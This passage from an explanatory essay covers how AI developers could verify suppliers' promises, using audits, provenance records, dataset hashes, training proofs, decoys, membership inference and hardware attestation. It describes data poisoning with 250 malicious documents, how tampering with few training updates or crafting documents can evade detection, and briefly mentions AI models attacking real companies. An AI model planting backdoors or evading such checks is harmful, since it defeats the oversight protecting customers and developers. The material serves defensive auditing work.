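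Having the buyer pay for the audit may help less with data suppliers than with clothing factories. A clothing brand gains little from a factory's locked fire exit and could suffer badly if the public finds out about it. But a developer may gain a great deal from data of doubtful origin, and may prefer not to know much about where it came from. If Alder chose and paid the auditor of its own data broker, the auditor might learn that Alder also preferred reports that listed few problems.

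The Gujarat auditors also reported a number that could be compared with a legal limit. Most AI suppliers face vaguer standards, such as "appropriate" safeguards or "reasonable" efforts. Two auditors could honestly disagree about whether Birch's safeguards are appropriate, so it would be harder to reward the accurate one. A regulator that could close a plant read the pollution reports, while SOC 2 reports go to a restricted group, mostly customers, who may need the supplier too badly to leave.

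Repeat checks are useful for only some kinds of work. A factory that emits too much dust on Monday will probably still do so when the engineer returns on Thursday. Similarly, a developer can have other experts relabel a sample of Birch's items, run new tests on a grader it has bought, or check whether former workers' logins still work.

An auditor cannot re-examine a dataset that has been deleted. OpenAI's data terms require a supplier to delete data on request and certify the deletion. Suppose Cedar deletes Alder's chats and signs the certification. An auditor who visits the next day finds empty folders, but she would find the same if an employee had copied the chats to a private drive the week before. It is just as hard to check afterward whether a worker asked a chatbot for an answer last spring.

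To check these promises, an auditor needs records made at the time of the event. OpenAI's security terms help by requiring suppliers to log what administrators do and to hand over the logs on request. In Cedar's case, though, the administrators who could copy the chats might also be able to edit the logs.

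## What would it take to verify a promise along the whole supply chain?

Even a log that nobody can edit is of little use if the promise is too vague to check against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says outsiders seldom verify AI companies' safety claims, partly because the companies haven't made claims specific enough to verify. The paper is a proposal led by AVERI, a think tank that promotes independent audits of leading AI developers.

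### A promise that someone could check

A checkable promise states what will or won't happen, which suppliers it covers, what evidence they will keep and who may inspect it. Alder, the invented developer, told its customers only "We do not train our models on your chats." It could instead write:

> From 1 March 2027, no business customer's chat will enter the training data of any model, ours or another company's. This promise covers Alder, Birch, Cedar and every other firm that can read chats, all of which we name on our website. Each firm will log every time someone opens or copies a chat, and send the log within an hour to an archive that the firm cannot edit. An auditor our customers choose may inspect the archive, the training data and the premises of any of these firms, and will publish the result. If we break this promise, we will tell the affected customers within ten days and refund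 a year's fees.

The archive makes it harder for Cedar's administrators to copy chats and then erase the evidence. The refund gives customers a remedy, which the original promise lacked. Alder would need every contract, down to the lowest tier, to give the auditor access.

Lawyers could still find gaps in this wording. For example, if a model is given real chats and then generates synthetic ones in the same style, it is unclear whether a customer's chat has entered the training data. The wording is also riskier for Alder, because one careless employee at Cedar could put Alder in breach. Few developers will make such a promise unless large customers or the law require it.

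### Records that travel with the data

A useful provenance record gives an item's source, collector, date and licence, and names any model that generated or rewrote it. Each firm that handles the item adds a signed entry. An AI bill of materials summarises this information for a finished model, listing the datasets, base model and software, with their versions and suppliers. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, both have sections for models and datasets.

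These records make a seller's account specific enough to check. If a broker records that a photographer in Recife licensed a picture in May, someone can phone her to confirm it. The records also help with recalls, because a developer that learns of a problem in one dataset can look up which of its models used the dataset.

But a record contains only what somebody entered. A broker can sign a false record or unknowingly pass on a mistake made two tiers earlier. A bill of materials also has to list the datasets inside other datasets. One that named only SlimPajama would not have shown Adobe that SlimPajama might contain Books3.

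### What random checks can find

Alder could test a seller's records by picking items at random and tracing each to its source. If a fraction f of the items is faulty, a single check misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, Alder needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

checks. That is about 300 if 1% of the items are faulty and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. Tracing 300 photographs at an hour each would take one person about two months, which a developer spending millions on data can afford. If all 300 turn out fine, Alder can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the collection is faulty.

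Random checks are much less likely to catch sabotage than carelessness, because carelessness leaves faults throughout the data. In the poisoning experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a behaviour in a model. If a supplier hid 250 among 100 million, Alder would need about 1.2 million random checks to be likely to find one. At a minute each, that is roughly ten years' work for one person, even if the reader recognises every malicious document on sight.

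Screening software does better if Alder knows what to look for. Suppose a program reads all 100 million documents, catches the 250 bad ones and wrongly flags one harmless document in 10,000. People would then need about 170 hours to read the roughly 10,250 flagged documents. Nearly all the flags would be false, as Amazon's were, but here each takes only a minute to check. But an attacker can write documents that the program doesn't flag.

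### Committing to a dataset before training

A developer can also commit to its training data without revealing it. Before training starts, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the data, a code that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. If Alder later showed an auditor a cleaner dataset, its hash would not match the published one.

Alder can prove that one document is in the dataset without revealing the rest. It can hash every document, then hash the resulting codes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For a collection of 100 million documents, Alder would show the auditor the document and about 27 codes, from which the auditor could recalculate the final code that Alder published.

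Suppliers could also record a dated hash of each file they deliver. If malicious documents turned up a year later, investigators could use the hashes to check whether the documents were already in the supplier's file or were added afterwards. But a dated hash shows only that a dataset existed on that date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the seller had any right to the contents, or that Alder trained its model only on that dataset.

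### Proving what a model trained on

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to connect the dataset to the finished model. They called the problem proof-of-training-data, and their method works roughly as follows:

1. The developer hashes every training item and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing one bit of one item would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't work backwards from the finished model to a convenient dataset.
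3. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. It gives them to a verifier with the data and the code.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that came just before it. Models do this briefly, then partly forget.
5. The verifier repeats any suspicious stretch of training and compares the results.

The researchers trained a small model, GPT-2, and simulated several frauds. When they joined the start of one training run to the end of another, the model's memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. The tests could also detect when a developer had skipped part of the data it declared. They require 1.3% as much computing as the training if the verifier samples 1% of the data. Repeating stretches of training takes additional computing.

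Undeclared data is harder to detect, because a verifier can't test whether a model has memorised a text she has never seen. Large additions changed the weights enough to look suspicious, but a modest addition in a few places would escape detection. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance, so it can't cover bought training tasks. The verifier has to see the data and weights, so the developer must trust another outside firm with its secrets.

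In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that detects undeclared training data. It records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, with a hash of the data the developer says it used. It replays a random 1% of the updates to check whether that data produces the recorded result. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected data that had been added, left out or substituted in the amounts that poisoning attacks need. With the system running, training the largest model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

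In those tests, the tampering was spread evenly over the training run. The sampling formula suggests that tampering with fewer updates would be harder to catch. If only a replay can expose a bad update, replaying 1% of updates gives a 95% chance of catching an attacker who tampers with 300 of them, but only a 1% chance of catching an attacker who tampers with one. The faster version of the system also relies on a disguised program that the developer supposedly can't imitate or take apart. And a model with 2 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

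Zero-knowledge proofs avoid some of these assumptions. They let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a computation without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that checking a proof is quick but producing it is slow. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A supplier that adapts a public model in 1,000 steps could prove the whole job in one and a half to three days. For a leading model trained from scratch on thousands of chips, a proof would require a prohibitive amount of computation.

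Auditors may not need a proof of every step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes *ZkAudit*, a system in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then check facts about the hidden data, such as how many items came from a particular website. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a weaker proof that takes less computation, that a hidden model gets a claimed score on texts the auditor supplies. The computation needed doesn't grow with the length of training, but auditors can't tell from a score which data produced it.

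All these methods cover only the last step in the supply chain. They can show that Alder trained on the file it declared, but the proof would still be valid if a broker had put stolen photographs or 250 malicious documents into that file before Alder hashed it.

### Decoys and statistical tests

Owners of mailing lists have long added false addresses to them to catch buyers who use the list without permission. Alder could similarly plant 300 invented chats among those it sends to Birch, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at one of those addresses, somebody has leaked the chat. Giving each supplier different decoys would help Alder identify the source of the leak.

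By the same sampling arithmetic, a thief who copies a random 1% of the chats has about a 95% chance of picking up at least one of the 300 decoys. But Alder learns of the theft only if somebody uses a decoy, so seeing no decoy used is weak evidence that nothing was stolen. A careful thief might also recognise the invented chats and remove them.

Decoys can also test whether annotators do their own work. A contractor can plant questions that popular chatbots get wrong in a recognisable way, then look for workers who submit the same mistakes. The test stops working once the chatbots improve or workers tell each other which questions are planted.

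When the suspected misuse is training, Alder can examine the resulting model. Membership inference tests check whether a model predicts a text suspiciously well, but they are still poor at judging single documents. In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark covering all the main stages of training, the best test reached an AUC of only 0.68. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, that test would correctly pick the training text 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An author would need much stronger evidence to prove that a model was trained on her novel.

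Fine-tuned models reveal more about their training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces a test that compares a model with its version from before fine-tuning, at places where the model predicts the next word wrongly. If fine-tuning made the right word more likely even there, the text was probably in the training data. The test found 14.0% of training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other records. Earlier methods found 1.8% at the same error rate.

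A test that misses 86% of records can still be useful to Alder, because Alder has many records. Suppose Cedar fine-tuned a public language model on 20,000 of Alder's chats. At these rates, the test would flag about 2,800 of them, compared with about 20 if Cedar had used none. Alder would need access to the probabilities Cedar's model computes, and it couldn't be sure that the published error rates held for its own chats.

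Alder could solve the second problem with decoys. It writes 1,000 invented chats, picks 500 at random to send to Birch and keeps the other 500 secret. The two groups differ only by chance, so if Cedar's model predicts the sent chats better by more than chance would explain, Cedar almost certainly trained on them. Even a test with an AUC of 0.68 would be enough. With groups of this size, chance alone typically moves the AUC about 0.018 away from 0.5 (√(1001 / (12 × 500 × 500))), and 0.68 is about ten times as far. Alder has to set this up before it sends any chats, and few developers would think to.

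### Asking the hardware

For cloud hosts, the chips themselves can supply some of the evidence. Suppose Alder wants to run its model at Elm, the invented cloud company, without letting Elm's staff read the weights. With confidential computing, the process is roughly this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads and signs the result with its key. This signed statement is a hardware attestation.
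3. Alder checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the hash matches software it has approved.
4. Only then does Alder send the key that decrypts the weights, which stay encrypted whenever they are outside the protected part of the machine.

Attestation can also support a promise of zero data retention. If the approved software can't store prompts, attestation gives Alder's customers better evidence than an Elm manager's signature. But it can't control what people do with what they see, so a reviewer who opens a flagged chat can still photograph the screen.

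This approach is fast, but Xia and colleagues point out that the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. It is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025 academics demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secrets that current confidential computing was supposed to protect. Hosts have unrestricted physical access to their servers, so attestation would answer only part of Habryka's argument about Anthropic's weights. It would make theft by a host's staff harder and would stop a curious administrator, but it might not stop a well-equipped team acting on an executive's orders.

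Secure hardware could also protect evaluators and developers from each other by letting an evaluator run secret questions on a secret model. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips, though by January 2026 only with small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

### Ten fairly reliable suppliers

Suppose Alder's promise depends on ten suppliers, and each has a 95% chance of complying fully in a given year. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, each supplier would need about a 99.5% chance of complying.

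Several suppliers may use the same software library or hire the same subcontractor, so they tend to fail together. The chance of a year without any failure is therefore higher than the 60% for independent suppliers, but any failures that do happen are likely to affect more suppliers at once.

A developer could also improve these odds cheaply by giving fewer suppliers access to the data. If only five firms can read the chats, the chance that all of them comply rises to 77%, even if no firm becomes more reliable. A developer should ask whether all ten suppliers need the data before paying for elaborate checks on them.

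### Who would do the checking?

None of these methods helps much if the people running them depend on the company they are checking. The Gujarat experiment suggests that someone other than the company should choose and pay the auditor. Current American plans don't clearly provide for this. AI labs agreed in an accord with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

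Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators and industry levies as other possible sources of money. There is little evidence on which works best, so they don't recommend one, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Insurers seem promising because an insurer that accepts a flattering audit may later have to pay for the damage.

The auditors need supervision too. Desai, whose own firm sells AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California took a step in that direction in September, when it passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI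 auditors*, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

Auditors also have to reach the lower tiers. Only Cedar can let an auditor into its offices, so each contract in the chain has to grant the right of access. If one auditor inspects Birch for all its customers, the auditor can protect the customers' secrets with what merger lawyers call a clean team, whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. For promises about pay and support, the auditor could interview a random sample of workers from every tier without their managers present.

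To find out whether a cloud company notices misuse, an auditor has to open an ordinary account, send requests that break the rules and see how long the company takes to react. She would learn much less if the company knew about the account. Testing this way breaks the terms of service, so she would need a safe harbour, an advance promise that nobody will sue or ban her for testing in good faith.

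Contract workers often know about a problem long before an auditor does. A developer could put a link for confidential reports on the annotation screen, in the worker's language, and send the reports to someone outside the contractor. This would cost very little and would also reach workers at Cedar. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for a developer's employees, and rewards for people who reveal what a company has withheld from its auditors. Both ideas would work at least as well for contractors' staff, who usually risk less by offending the developer, though they have more to fear from their own employer.

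Finally, firms need to learn from one another's accidents, as airlines do from mandatory incident reports. Anthropic didn't discover that its models had attacked real companies until after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. If the labs had routinely shared such reports, someone might have checked Irregular's connection months earlier. OpenAI's data terms for suppliers make this sharing harder by limiting whom a supplier may tell about a breach. A shared database could omit customers' names and still warn everyone about a tampered library or a contractor that fails to close old accounts.

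### Do AVERI's assurance levels reach suppliers?

AVERI led work on the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* presents the organisation mainly as a think tank that will run some pilot audits, not as a future auditor. The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. Its costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed heavy investment.

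| Level | Length and access | Cost | Feasible from | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; logs, samples of training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | Collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
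| AAL-4 | Continuous; surprise inspections, checks on the chips | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can give a wrong picture of the company's overall risk. For example, an audit of Anthropic's public version of Claude would have found working bioweapon filters, while an audit of the whole company might have discovered that 50,000 workers on its contractor platforms were using models without those filters.

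The same argument applies beyond the company. An auditor could be right about everything inside Alder and still be wrong about whether the promise to its customers holds, because Cedar has the chats. Yet the plan's list of what auditors should receive covers almost entirely the developer's own systems, records and staff. An entry on inquiries with external parties is the closest it comes to suppliers. The flow-down agreements the plan discusses are for specialists whom the lead auditor hires. At AAL-2, an auditor would probably find Alder's contract with Birch and could read it, but she would have no evident right to enter Birch's offices, let alone Cedar's.

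The plan could cover suppliers without much redesign. It already advises auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. If Birch wouldn't name its subcontractors, the auditor could report Alder's promise as unverified, which would give Alder a reason to press Birch. The plan also calls for an audit's conclusions to lapse when something important changes, and a new supplier with access to chats or weights should count as such a change. The lapse rule matters even when suppliers stay the same, because AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

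Cost is a bigger obstacle. A developer can pay $1 million for its own audit, but a small annotation firm can't, and auditing ten suppliers at that price would cost $10 million. A few cheap, targeted checks are more realistic for most suppliers. For each kind of promise, the table gives the strongest check that seems practical now.

| Promise | Strongest check available now | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
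|---|---|---|---|
| We have the right to use our training data | Signed provenance records, with 300 random items traced to their owners | About 300 hours of work | Faults in less than about 1% of items |
| We trained only on the data we declared | Hashes committed in advance, with 1% of updates replayed | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, for a small model | Whether the declared data are lawful or clean; whether the method works for the largest models |
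| Nobody trains on customers' chats | Decoy chats, with a random half held back, and tests on suppliers' models | Writing the decoys and getting access to the models | Training by firms whose models nobody can test |
| People did our annotation | Planted questions that chatbots get wrong | Pay for the extra tasks | Work by people who check or edit a chatbot's answers |
| Annotators get fair pay and support | Private interviews with a random sample from every tier | Staff time and travel | Conditions at subcontractors that nobody has named |
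| Independent experts tested the model | An AAL-1 audit, using questions the developer has never seen | $300,000–$600,000 | Deliberate concealment; versions the auditor never saw |
| Our partners enforce our usage rules | Auditors who pose as misusers on each platform | Staff time and a legal safe harbour | Misuse spread over several platforms; classified use |
| Our cloud host cannot read the weights | Hardware attestation and attempted break-ins | Suitable chips and specialist testers | Flaws in the chips, skilled physical attacks, copies kept elsewhere |
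| Our suppliers delete data when they should | Attested software for automated work; access logs in an outside archive for people | Storage and some new software | Photographs of screens; copies made outside the logged system |
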